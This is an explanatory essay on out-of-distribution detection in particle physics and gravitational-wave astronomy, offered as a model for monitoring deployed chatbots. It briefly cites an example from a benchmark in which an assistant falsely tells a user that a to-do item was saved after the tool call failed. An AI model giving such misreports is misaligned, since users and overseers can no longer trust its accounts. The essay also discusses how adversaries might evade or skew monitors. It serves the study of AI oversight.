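# Out-of-distribution detection in the physical sciences as a model for monitoring deployed AI systems

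## Out-of-distribution inputs, anomaly scores and false alarms

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike the data used to build a model or a measuring system. Surveys such as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) cover it alongside the related tasks of anomaly detection, novelty detection, outlier detection and open-set recognition. It is needed because developers usually assume that a model will receive the same kind of data in use as in training, which is often false outside a laboratory. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls this the closed-world assumption.

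Physicists and astronomers look for data that do not fit the expected pattern, because a strange event may be a new particle or a fault in the equipment. Much of their statistical work involves estimating how often chance or a fault would produce something equally strange. Companies that run AI systems seem to face a similar problem. A popular chatbot receives an enormous number of messages, a few of which resemble nothing in its training data, and some of those lead to harm.

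### In distribution and out of distribution

In-distribution data come from the same source and conditions as the data used to build a model or detector. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that the process that produced the training data would rarely or never generate. For a model that predicts labels Y from inputs X, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines new data as in distribution when X and Y have the same joint probability distribution as in training, and as out of distribution otherwise. The paper distinguishes two kinds of shift. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the labels stays the same, as when the training photographs show dogs on grass and the new one shows a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. In a semantic shift, that relation changes, as when a classifier with only the labels "dog" and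 "cat" is shown a fox.

Many collisions at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, for example, produce jets, which are narrow sprays of particles. Most jets come from ordinary quarks and gluons and are called QCD jets, after quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force. If physicists train an anomaly detector on QCD jets alone, a new QCD jet is in distribution, even though no two jets are identical. A jet from the decay of a top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle, is out of distribution. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (Amram, Letizia and Kuusela, 2026) reports that a detector trained this way does flag top jets as anomalous. Physicists have known about top quarks for decades, but top jets still count as out of distribution here because the term describes an input relative to the training set, whether or not the input is new to science.

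The chatbot example comes from *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). In the training conversations, the assistant's calls to outside functions, such as one that adds an item to a to-do list, always succeed, so a conversation in which a call returns an error is out of distribution. In the example, the assistant gets such an error but assures the user that the item is on the list.

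Whether an input counts as out-of-distribution depends on whether it is compared with the domain the system was designed for, the training data, or what the model learned. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a system that reads traffic signs for a car sold in Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside the domain the engineers designed the car for. A rare European sign lies inside that domain, but the training set may contain only a few pictures of it. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that the training set covers. Comparing inputs with the training data can expose the Chinese sign and perhaps the rare European one, but not the sign the model failed to learn.

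Unusual, wrong and unsafe are different things, and confusing them causes much of the trouble in this subject. Black hole mergers are rare, but gravitational-wave observatories detect them at rates consistent with theory, so *Unknown Unknowns* (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro et al., 2026) counts them as successful predictions. The OPERA experiment's 2011 measurement of neutrinos apparently travelling faster than light was both unusual and wrong, because of a fault in the timing equipment. A friendly chatbot conversation in Swahili is unusual for a monitor trained on English data, but harmless. A request in plain English for dangerous instructions may resemble hundreds of training examples and still be unsafe. An anomaly detector measures only how far an input is from the ordinary, so catching that request is the job of a guard model, a classifier trained on labelled examples to judge whether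 a conversation is unsafe.

Sometimes no single input is unusual, but the number of them is. Amram and colleagues call this a collective anomaly and give the example of a small bump on a smoothly falling curve. Any event in the bump could be an ordinary one, and the excess shows only when one counts the events. The ordinary data may also change over time or from place to place, which machine-learning researchers call distribution shift. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night.

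### Four ways to score an input

A detector gives each input an anomaly score, which is higher when the input looks less like the ordinary data. Some authors reverse the scale, but from here on a higher score always means a more unusual input. Four families of score recur across the sciences and in work on language models.

One anomaly score is reconstruction error. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each input into a shorter list of numbers and then rebuilds the original from it. After training on ordinary data, it rebuilds similar data well, and the squared difference between an input and its reconstruction serves as the score. The method tends to give complicated inputs higher scores, whether or not they are new. An autoencoder trained on QCD jets flags top jets, but Amram and colleagues point out that one trained on top jets is poor at flagging QCD jets, which have a simpler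 structure and are easier to rebuild.

Another anomaly score is probability under a generative model, which describes how the data as a whole are distributed. In physics the score amounts to 1/p(x), where p is the probability density of the background, the ordinary events from which something new must be distinguished. For text the usual quantity is perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or a piece of one), and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to a choice among 20 equally likely tokens at every step. Low probability can be an unreliable sign that an input is unusual. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) found that several kinds of generative model, trained on photographs of common objects such as dogs, trucks and horses, gave a higher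 likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to photographs of the kind they had trained on. The variables chosen to describe the inputs also affect which ones count as improbable.

The Mahalanobis distance works on a neural network's internal activations. One records the activations f(x) for many ordinary inputs, computes their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, and scores a new input by

D²(x) = (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)

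With a single activation, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With thousands of activations, the matrix Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which ordinary inputs vary a lot and more weight to those in which they vary little, so a small step in an unusual direction can increase D more than a large step in a common one. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) applies this distance to image classifiers, with a separate mean for each class and the distance to the nearest class as the score. In one test, the method rejected 90.9% of images from a different collection at a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images, compared with 45.6% for the best earlier method. Feng and colleagues use a version for conversations, with one mean and one covariance matrix for all the safe ones.

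The easiest anomaly score to obtain is based on a classifier's own confidence, since it requires nothing beyond the classifier. The classifier divides a total probability of 1 among its classes. The largest share is its confidence, and the score is 1 minus that share. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed this score as a baseline and warned that the confidence is misleading when viewed in isolation. Lee and colleagues explain that confidence is high for an input far from the boundary between any two classes, even if the input is also far from all the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) shows a model whose confidence on pictures of dogs, a class new to it, overlaps entirely with its confidence on pictures of trucks, a familiar class.

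### From a score to an alarm

A detector turns anomaly scores into alarms by flagging every input whose score exceeds a fixed threshold. The false positive rate is the fraction of ordinary inputs that it flags, and recall is the fraction it flags of the inputs it is meant to catch. Particle physicists call these the background misidentification rate and the signal efficiency, as *VERaiPHY*, a primer on statistics for machine learning in physics, notes (Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues, 2026). The flag rate is the fraction of all inputs that the detector flags. An operator can measure the flag rate directly on a running system, but measuring the false positive rate or recall requires knowing which inputs were ordinary.

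Lowering the threshold raises recall and the false positive rate together. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. A detector that guesses at random traces the diagonal, and a perfect one passes through the corner where recall is 100% and the false positive rate is zero. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. This area can overstate how useful a detector is for monitoring, because it averages recall over every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, whereas an operator with millions of inputs can tolerate only very low rates.

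To set the threshold, one scores a set of data known or assumed to be ordinary and picks the level that only a tolerable fraction exceeds. Feng and colleagues use 2,160 safe conversations and a target of 1%, so about 22 of them score above the threshold. Recall is harder to measure because nobody has a sample of anomalies that haven't occurred yet. Physicists often estimate it with an injection test, in which they add known artificial signals to the data and count how many the detector finds. The result holds for the kinds of signal they injected and may be too optimistic for others.

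### Ranks and exchangeability

A raw score of, say, 73 means little until one knows what ordinary inputs score. Conformal methods, a family of statistical techniques, replace the score with a rank. One sets aside n ordinary inputs that played no part in training the detector, scores them, and computes for each new input

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

If 4 out of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, p is 5/1000, or 0.005. If the operator flags an input whenever p is at most some level α, the chance of flagging an ordinary input is at most α. This bound holds whatever detector produced the scores, as *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) stresses, but a poor detector will have low recall.

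The number of calibration points, n, limits the method's resolution. The p-value can never fall below 1/(n + 1), so 999 calibration points cannot give a value below 0.001, however unusual the input. *Beyond Validity* (2026) considers an idealised detector that separates anomalies from ordinary data perfectly, and even then every anomaly gets a p-value of exactly 1/(n + 1).

The guarantee also requires exchangeability, which means that the calibration inputs and a new ordinary input would be just as probable in any other order. Independent draws from one fixed source meet this condition, but measurements that drift over time do not. Hennhöfer and colleagues say that the condition is not always realistic, though statisticians have developed extensions that relax it.

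Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration sets that one might have collected. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) consider a practitioner who has only one set, which may be unrepresentative by chance, and uses it for every future input. With 999 calibration points and α at 1%, the true false positive rate falls between roughly 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets. Bates and colleagues construct stricter p-values whose guarantee holds, with high probability, for the set in hand, though using them sometimes reduces recall.

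Calibration data that are assumed to be ordinary may contain some of the anomalies the detector is meant to catch. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) shows that if these anomalies mostly score higher than ordinary data, as they should with a reasonable detector, the p-values become too large and the detector misses more anomalies. If they score lower, which an adversary might arrange, the false positive rate can rise above α.

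### When harmful inputs are rare

A p-value of 0.001 means that an ordinary input would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of scoring at least this high. The probability that the input is ordinary can be very different, because it also depends on the base rate, the fraction of all inputs that are of the kind one wants to catch.

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 10 are harmful, and its monitor flags 9 of those 10, a recall of 90%. The monitor's usefulness also depends on how many of the 999,990 harmless inputs it flags.

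| False positive rate | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 9 | 1.8% |
| 0.0009% | about 9 | 9 | 50% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, a reviewer reads about 1,100 conversations for each harmful one. At 0.05%, the reviewer reads 57. These figures would be worse in practice, because the table holds recall at 90% as the threshold rises, when recall would actually fall. Physicists call the share in the last column purity, and Grosso and colleagues also note that an excellent classifier may still give low purity when the signal is rare. Reaching the bottom row by ranks alone would take more than 111,000 calibration inputs, all known to be ordinary.

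The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is designed to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. It sorts the p-values of m inputs from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most kα/m, and flags the first k inputs. Bates and colleagues prove that with conformal p-values it keeps this rate below α, again on average over calibration samples. But it still needs a lot of calibration data. With a million inputs and α at 10%, raising ten alarms requires ten p-values no larger than one in a million, and hence about a million calibration points. With 999 points, the procedure would almost always flag nothing.

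### False alarms over time, and the universality assumption

A false positive rate is a fraction, whereas the false-alarm rate is the expected number of false alarms per unit of time at a given score or higher. If the million inputs above arrive in one day, a false positive rate of 0.05% produces about 500 false alarms a day. If traffic doubles, the false-alarm rate rises to about 1,000 a day, although the false positive rate is unchanged. Anyone deciding how many reviewers to hire needs the false-alarm rate.

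The number of places searched also matters. A p-value of 0.001 is impressive in a single test, but across 1,000 independent tests, the probability of getting at least one such result by chance is 63%. Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect, and they call the correction for it a trials factor. Particle physicists normally require a p-value of about 3 in 10 million before they claim a discovery. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues write that physicists became this strict because several weaker anomalies disappeared as more data came in, including an excess of photon pairs at the LHC in 2015.

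Every number in this section, from the threshold to the false-alarm rate, comes from a sample of ordinary data collected earlier. Using these numbers later means assuming that new ordinary data will be like that sample. From here on, "universality assumption" means the assumption that ordinary data follow one fixed law, so that a background measured on one sample holds for the next. Physicists use the word "universality" for other things. The universality assumption is a belief about the world, while exchangeability is a mathematical condition on one calibration set and the inputs compared with it. Someone who holds the belief has a reason to expect the condition to hold repeatedly.

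Physicists have good reason for that belief, since protons will collide next year under the same laws as this year. Their reason is still incomplete, because instruments age and simulations contain errors. Amram and colleagues warn that if the background estimate is too imprecise, a statistical test may find a discrepancy in data that contain no new physics.

Chatbot users are under no comparable constraint to behave as they did in the past. They bring new tasks and new languages, and some deliberately try to evade the monitor. The following cases are meant to settle how much of the physicists' practice still works under these conditions. They address whether a background measured on past traffic can be used to set a monitor's false-alarm rate on future traffic, and whether the inputs it flags include enough harmful ones to be worth a reviewer's time.

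## How the CMS trigger keeps unusual collisions within a fixed rate

The Compact Muon Solenoid (CMS) is one of the two large general-purpose experiments at the LHC. Bunches of protons cross at its centre about 40 million times a second, and the detector produces more than 60 terabytes of data per second, according to Zipper's *Real-time Anomaly Detection in the CMS Experiment* (2024). CMS can't store nearly that much, so it discards almost every collision, or "event", within moments.

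A two-stage filter called the trigger chooses which events to keep. The Level-1 trigger runs on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular calculation. It has about 4 microseconds per event and passes on about 100,000 events a second, or 1 in 400. A farm of ordinary computers then examines those more thoroughly and keeps about 1,000 a second for detailed analysis (Gandrakota, 2024, *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment*). Some companies filter chatbot traffic in two stages for a similar reason, but they can often save a conversation and look at it again, whereas CMS cannot recover an event rejected at Level 1.

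In 2024 the conventional Level-1 trigger consisted of 141 purpose-built algorithms, and an event passed if any one of them accepted it. Each algorithm is designed to select a kind of event that physicists thought of in advance, which leaves gaps. *Chopping and distilling variational autoencoders for real-time anomaly detection* (2026) points out that CMS has algorithms for one electron and for two electrons, but none for four electrons or for two electrons and two muons. The more general algorithms accept many kinds of event, but only above a high momentum threshold, to avoid accepting too many. *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (Gerlach, Kauffman and Mallampalli, 2025) notes that this severely limits how much new physics involving low-energy particles they can detect. CMS added two anomaly detectors, AXOL1TL and CICADA,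 to cover some of these gaps.

### Training on random collisions

Both detectors learn what is ordinary from "zero bias" data, a random sample of collisions that CMS records without any selection. *Realtime Anomaly Detection with the CMS Level-1 Global Trigger Test Crate* (Pearkes, 2023) describes a sample of 10.5 million events from 2023, half for training AXOL1TL and half for testing it. The sample needs no labels or simulation. It may contain a few events from an unknown particle, but at their natural rate these are far too rare to affect what the network learns, so contamination of the reference data, which can spoil a conformal p-value, is a minor worry here.

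AXOL1TL works on objects that the Level-1 hardware has already reconstructed. Its inputs are the momenta and directions of up to ten jets, four muons and four electrons or photons, plus the missing transverse momentum, an imbalance that can mean a particle escaped unseen. It is a variational autoencoder, which compresses an event into a short list of bell curves instead of plain numbers, each with a mean μᵢ and a width σᵢ. The 2024 version used eight. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

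loss = ‖x − x′‖² + KL

The first term is the reconstruction error for an event x rebuilt as x′. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises bell curves that differ from the standard one with mean 0 and width 1:

KL = ½ Σ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²)

This penalty keeps the means of ordinary events close to zero, while unusual events tend to have means farther from zero. The 2024 version computed its score from the means alone, as Σ μᵢ². Computing the means requires only the encoder, the half of the network that compresses the event, so the developers could leave out the half that rebuilds it. Pearkes notes that this halved both the size of the network and the time it took. They needed the reduction because AXOL1TL has only 50 nanoseconds to produce a score.

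In 2025 CMS changed how AXOL1TL scores events. Version 5 uses the squared reconstruction error, Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)², according to Giacalone (2026), in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*. It also has an extra network, trained without labels, that extracts a short list of features from each event. The Fast Machine Learning Foundation's *Anomaly Detection for New Physics at CMS Level 1 Trigger* explains that the autoencoder now compresses and rebuilds these features, so x in the formula stands for them rather than the raw event. Vami (2026), in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*, still describes AXOL1TL as running only its encoder, which is correct for the version that collected the 2024 data.

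CICADA acts earlier, before the hardware has identified any jets or electrons. Its input is a coarse picture of the energy in the calorimeter, the part of CMS that measures particles' energy by absorbing them. The picture treats the cylindrical calorimeter as an unrolled grid of 18 by 14 regions, or 252 pixels. A convolutional autoencoder, which uses layers common in image recognition, compresses and rebuilds the picture, and the score comes from the mean squared error between the original and rebuilt pixels.

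That network has about 300,000 parameters, too many for the Level-1 hardware. The developers therefore use knowledge distillation, training a "student" network of about 10,000 parameters to predict the large "teacher" network's score directly from the picture, without reconstructing the picture. The student's target is the logarithm of the teacher's error, which narrows the range of values. On simulated signals, the student did better than the teacher. Kennedy (2025), in *CICADA*, attributes this to the teacher being "too good" at reconstructing events, so that some unusual ones get low scores.

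Vami says that no hypothesis about the signal enters at any stage, because both detectors train on zero bias data. But CICADA's student also trains on some events known to score highly, a technique called outlier exposure. Gerlach and colleagues explain that the developers add these events because nearly all zero bias events have low scores. In Gerlach and colleagues' study, the added events were simulated pairs of top quarks. The student still learns the teacher's score for each event, not a label such as "new physics", but it probably predicts high scores best for events like the ones in its training set.

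### How many events CMS can afford to keep

To set each threshold, CMS decides how many events per second an anomaly detector may select, then finds the score that gives this rate. *Anomaly Detection in the CMS L1 Trigger with AXOL1TL* (Quinnan, 2025) lists five thresholds for AXOL1TL, with target rates from 10 to 1,000 events per second. In 2024, CMS stored a reduced record of each event above the "nominal" threshold and fully reconstructed those above the "very tight" threshold.

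This procedure fixes the flag rate. Pearkes (2025) gives a target of 250 events a second for each CMS detector, which would come to about 22 million a day if the LHC ran without a break. Nearly all the flagged events are ordinary. CMS accepts that because physicists later analyse the events in bulk instead of examining them one by one, so a false alarm uses only some bandwidth and disk space. A monitor that sends its alarms to human reviewers can raise far fewer alarms.

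The target of 250 counts only unique events, meaning those that no other Level-1 algorithm selects. An event that CMS would have kept anyway adds nothing to the Level-1 rate. The CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026) reports that the two detectors selected more than four billion events in 2024, including almost 740 million unique ones. Nearly all of them came from AXOL1TL. CICADA's counts are in the range of 6 to 14 million, because it was in operation for only 1 to 2% of the data. The CMS Collaboration gives these figures for AXOL1TL:

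| Threshold | Events selected | Unique events | Unique share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 4,216 million | 738 million | 17% |
| Tight | 2,617 million | 318 million | 12% |
| Very tight | 948 million | 48 million | 5% |

The rows overlap because an event above the very tight threshold is also above the other two. At the medium threshold, AXOL1TL selected about 1,500 events a second. Of these, 17% were unique, or roughly 260 a second, which is close to the target and about a quarter of 1% of the Level-1 rate. Vami puts the fraction at less than 1%.

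The share of events that only AXOL1TL selects falls as the threshold rises, so conventional algorithms already select most of the events it scores as most anomalous. The CMS Collaboration acknowledges that both detectors tend to select crowded, high-energy events. This is a weakness because they were meant partly to catch low-energy signals. *DECADE* (2025) proposes letting the threshold vary with an observable such as momentum, so that a low-momentum event has to be unusual only in comparison with other low-momentum events. In tests, this method improved recall for low-momentum signals and needed little extra hardware.

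A rate budget also lets an experiment introduce a new anomaly detector cautiously. ATLAS, the other general-purpose experiment at the LHC, has installed one called GELATO at both stages of its trigger. Giacalone reports that GELATO selects 1 event a second at Level 1 while ATLAS studies how to reach the intended 500.

### Comparing detectors at equal rate

Any detector can catch more signals by flagging more events, so a fair comparison measures each detector's recall at the same fixed rate. For AXOL1TL, the CMS Collaboration reports an area under the ROC curve of only 0.72 for Higgs bosons that decay into four b quarks, compared with 0.98 for pairs of top quarks. This area is a poor substitute for recall at a fixed rate, because most of it corresponds to rates that the trigger could never sustain.

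AXOL1TL is more useful for this decay at event rates the trigger can sustain than the 0.72 figure suggests. Pearkes reports a simulation in which each Higgs boson decays into two lighter hypothetical particles, each of which decays into two b quarks. The test measured how many more of these events the trigger would keep if CMS added AXOL1TL to its 2023 algorithms, which together selected about 110,000 events a second.

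| Rate allowed for AXOL1TL | Increase in recall |
|---|---|
| 1,000 events a second | 46% |
| 5,000 events a second | 100% |
| 10,000 events a second | 133% |

The percentages are relative to the number of these Higgs events that the conventional trigger keeps. Adding AXOL1TL at 1,000 events a second would keep 146 for every 100 kept before, with less than 1% more data. Each additional thousand events a second brings a smaller gain. The gain is large partly because the conventional trigger misses most of these Higgs events. It must keep fewer than 43% of them, because otherwise an increase of 133% would exceed the total.

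Holding the rate fixed also matters when CMS updates a detector. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection in the CMS Level-1 Trigger with AXOL1TL* (Giorgetti, 2025) reports that the 2025 model had a larger rate budget, which alone would have raised recall. Giacalone therefore compares versions 4 and 5 at equal total rate and finds that version 5 has higher recall for most of the simulated signals. Version 5 also beats a conventional trigger that selects events by the summed transverse momentum of their jets, and does so at a lower rate.

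All these results depend on signals that someone thought to simulate, so they have the same limitation as an injection test. Detection performance also varies widely among the simulated signals. For one hypothetical process that produces a diffuse spray of many low-energy particles, AXOL1TL's area under the ROC curve is only 0.65.

### Known particles in the selected data

CMS also checked the selected events for known particles. When an event contains two muons, their energies and directions give the mass of a single particle that would have produced both. Muon pairs from one type of particle form a peak at its mass, on top of the smooth spread of masses from unrelated muons. In the AXOL1TL sample, the CMS Collaboration found clear peaks for the J/psi, which is about three times as heavy as a proton, and for the Z boson, which is about 97 times as heavy. Relative to zero bias data, the selection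 enhanced the rarer and heavier Z more than the J/psi, even though AXOL1TL never calculates the mass of a muon pair.

The peaks show that the selected events contain real, well-measured physics and not mainly electronic noise, and that higher scores go with at least one kind of rarity. Vami's claim that the algorithm concentrates on exactly the events a physicist would consider interesting seems too strong. A Z boson gives its muons a lot of energy, and AXOL1TL favours energetic events, so a plain energy threshold would probably enhance the Z too. Physicists have known both particles for decades, and the conventional trigger already records them.

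The CMS Collaboration says the mass plot is not intended as a search. Finding a new particle would take a statistical analysis of many events, of the kind CMS has carried out offline on pairs of jets. Such an analysis is easier when the trigger doesn't create peaks of its own. Gandrakota examined the mass distributions of pairs of jets, muons and photons in the AXOL1TL data, and they seemed undistorted by the selection.

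### When the beam changes

Each time two bunches cross, many protons may collide at once, and the products overlap in the detector, an effect called pile-up. During the 2023 zero bias run that supplied the training data, the LHC held pile-up at about 62 simultaneous collisions. As a fill of protons circulates for hours, collisions use up the beam and pile-up eventually declines. The distribution of ordinary events therefore changes over a day, even though the protons obey the same physical laws throughout. The universality assumption can fail at CMS unless physicists take the state of the beam into account.

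AXOL1TL's score depends strongly on pile-up, because more collisions produce more objects and more total energy. In 2023 CMS looked for the event with the highest AXOL1TL score among those the conventional trigger had missed. It contained 12 jets, a low-energy muon and 75 reconstructed collision points, a number Zipper calls very unlikely given the usual pile-up. The event may simply have been an unusually crowded crossing. CICADA is less sensitive to pile-up, and Kennedy reports that its rate varied by up to about 20% with pile-up and calorimeter corrections. The CMS Collaboration concludes that both detectors need continuous monitoring and periodic retraining.

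*Towards a Self-Driving Trigger at the LHC* (Emami, Tosciri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could adjust the thresholds during a run. The study replayed public CMS data from 2016, so the system has not controlled a live experiment. The main test used a run of 16 hours and 28 minutes, from which CMS had saved 1.99 million zero bias events. The study used two simple triggers, one based on the summed momentum of the jets and the other on a small autoencoder trained on a different run. The autoencoder received the number of collision points as one of its 25 inputs, to help it account for pile-up.

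The researchers fixed each trigger's threshold so that 1 in 400 events passed at the start, equivalent to 100,000 a second at the LHC's full rate. As pile-up fell, scores fell too, so both triggers passed fewer events. Recall for simulated top quarks and Higgs bosons also declined. Giving the autoencoder the number of collision points was not enough to prevent this.

The remedy was a feedback controller of the kind that engineers use to hold a temperature steady. After each batch of 20,000 events, or about every 12 minutes, it measures the error e, the difference between the actual rate and the target of 100,000 a second. It then changes the threshold by

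Δu = K_p e + K_d (e − e_previous)

The first term responds to the size of the error and the second to how fast it is changing. The researchers chose the constants K_p and K_d using simulated data and left them unchanged for the real run. The controller kept the rate near the target, apart from random variation. Only about 50 events in each batch should pass, and chance alone moves that number by about 7 in either direction.

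Compared with fixed thresholds, the controller increased the number of signal events kept over a whole run by up to about 70% in simulation and up to 25% with real background data. The fixed thresholds let the rate fall below 100,000 a second and the controller used the idle capacity, so the two were not compared at equal rates. The gain is still worth having because capacity left unused during a run can't be used later, but it doesn't mean that the controller made either trigger better at telling signals from background.

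Emami and colleagues also let one controller adjust both triggers together. In the simplest version it minimises a cost

C = |r − r_target| / (4,000 events a second) + (1 − recall) / 0.05

where r is the total background rate and recall comes from simulated signals. Missing the target rate by 4,000 events a second costs as much as losing five percentage points of recall. Another version reserves half the rate for events that only the autoencoder selects, and a third penalises events that need a lot of computing later. The controller tries nearby pairs of thresholds on the latest batch and averages the best choices from the last five batches. In simulation it did almost as well as an impossible ideal that knew the next batch in advance.

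Holding the flag rate constant can hide a real change in the data. If a new process produced many high-scoring events, the controller would raise the threshold and discard some of them, just as it would if pile-up had increased. Physicists could still notice, because they can count the collision points and check whether pile-up explains the higher threshold. A company that kept a chatbot monitor at a fixed flag rate would need a comparable measurement of its traffic. Otherwise, a wave of new attacks could raise the threshold without increasing the number of flags.

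## How gravitational-wave searches measure their false-alarm rate

Gravitational-wave astronomers can tolerate very few false alarms, compared with millions a day for CMS, because telescopes around the world turn towards a patch of sky in response to their alerts. The astronomers therefore set thresholds by the false-alarm rate, which requires measuring how often noise alone would produce a given score.

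Gravitational waves are ripples in space caused by violent events such as mergers of black holes or neutron stars. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) has two detectors in the United States, at Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana. Each uses lasers to compare the lengths of two perpendicular arms. Even the most energetic sources typically change these lengths by about one part in 10²² (Tolley, 2024, *Improving the Detection of Gravitational-Wave Signals in Real Time*). LIGO made the first detection, called GW150914, in September 2015. During the fourth observing run, from May 2023 to November 2025, LIGO and its partner detectors in Italy and Japan found several signals a week, many of them lasting less than a second.

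### Glitches

Astronomers can't calculate how often detector noise will imitate a signal, because the noise isn't purely Gaussian (its fluctuations don't all follow a bell curve). The detectors also record short bursts of extra noise called glitches. *Measuring the rate of glitches in interferometric gravitational wave detectors* (Ashton, Talbot and colleagues, 2026) reports tens of glitches per hour. One common type, the blip glitch, resembles the signal from a merger of two heavy black holes. Researchers have compared the times of blip glitches with vibrations, cosmic rays and environmental sensor readings, but still don't know what causes most of them. No theory predicts how often glitches of a given shape will occur, and no one can shield a detector from gravitational waves to record a sample of pure noise.

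Searches for mergers reject many glitches by their shape. They compare the data with templates, which are predicted waveforms for different masses and spins. PyCBC Live, a program that does this within seconds of the data arriving, used about 700,000 templates in the fourth run. Each comparison gives a signal-to-noise ratio ρ, and the program records peaks where ρ exceeds about 5.5. A loud glitch can produce a high ρ with a template that it matches poorly, so the program also computes a quantity χ², which is about 1 if the power is spread over frequencies as the template predicts and is usually much larger for a glitch. Nitz, Dal Canton and colleagues (2018), in *PyCBC Live*, give the formula that reduces ρ when χ² is above 1:

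ρ′ = ρ / [(1 + (χ²)³) / 2]^(1/6)

A peak with ρ = 10 and χ² = 4 drops to ρ′ = 5.6, barely above the threshold. Unlike the CMS scores, which measure only how unusual the data are, ρ′ also depends on how well the data match a predicted signal.

The more powerful test requires the same signal in both detectors. Gravitational waves travel at the speed of light and take at most 10 milliseconds to get from one LIGO site to the other. PyCBC Live accepts a pair of peaks only if they come from the same template and lie within 15 milliseconds of each other, which leaves some room for timing errors. If glitches occur independently in the two detectors at rates r₁ and r₂, accidental pairs occur at a rate of r₁r₂Δt, where Δt is the full width of the window, here 30 milliseconds.

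Abac, Abouelfettouh and colleagues (2025), in *All-sky search for short gravitational-wave bursts*, report 1.24 blip glitches an hour at Hanford and 0.87 at Livingston during the first part of the fourth run. At those rates, a blip at each site would fall within the window about once in 13 years of joint observation. With 30 glitches of all kinds an hour at each site, there would be an accidental pair every five or six days, before any test of shape. Astronomers retracted one candidate from June 2023, GW230630_070659, which Ashton and colleagues find was probably such a pair.

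### Time slides

The formula for accidental pairs gives their number but not their scores, and an alert depends on the score. Astronomers measure how the scores are distributed with a method called time slides:

1. Search each detector's data separately, and record the time, template and strength of every peak.
2. Add a constant to all the times from one detector. The constant must be longer than the light travel time, and PyCBC Live uses multiples of 100 milliseconds.
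3. Look for coincidences between the shifted and unshifted peaks. No gravitational wave could have produced both halves of such a pair, so every pair is a false coincidence.
4. Score each pair in the same way as a real candidate.
5. Repeat with many different shifts, and count the background pairs that score at least as high as the candidate.

If there are n_b such pairs in a total background time T_b, the estimated false-alarm rate is n_b/T_b. *Systematic errors in estimation of gravitational-wave candidate significance* (2016) specifies that the shifted data must go through the same coincidence test as the real data. Otherwise the count would apply to a different search. Repeating the procedure with a new shift takes little computation, because it recombines the recorded peaks without repeating the slower comparison with templates.

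A short stretch of data can yield a surprisingly long background. With data of length T and shifts in steps of δ, there are about T/δ possible shifts. If the data pushed off one end wrap round to the other, each shift gives a background of length T. The total, as *The PyCBC search for gravitational waves from compact binary coalescence* (2015) also gives it, is

T_b = T²/δ

PyCBC Live keeps the last 5 hours (18,000 seconds) of peaks. Steps of 0.1 seconds allow 180,000 time shifts, which together give 3.24 billion seconds of background, or about 103 years. Nitz and colleagues therefore state that the program can measure false-alarm rates down to one per 100 years. For stronger candidates, it reports that rate as an upper limit.

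Analyses made after the event can use more data. For GW150914, astronomers took 16 days of observations and shifted them about 10 million times, which gave 608,000 years of background, according to *GW150914* (2016). The signal scored higher than anything in it. Tolley gives the probability that noise would produce at least one event with such a high score during the search:

p = 1 − exp[−T(1 + n_b)/T_b]

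With n_b = 0 this comes to 7 in 100 million. Any of the search's three template classes could have raised a false alarm, so the researchers multiplied by a trials factor of 3 and quoted 2 in 10 million. As in a conformal p-value, the formula adds 1 to the count n_b because a finite background cannot justify a probability of zero.

A background of 608,000 years from 16 days of data does not contain as much information as 608,000 years of observation would. The same glitches appear again and again in new pairings. Wąs, Bizouard and colleagues (2009), in *On the background estimation by time slides*, worked out the consequence for two detectors. If F is the true rate of accidental coincidences and R the number of shifts, the fractional error in the estimate of F is

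error = √[(1/R + p₁ + p₂) / (F T)]

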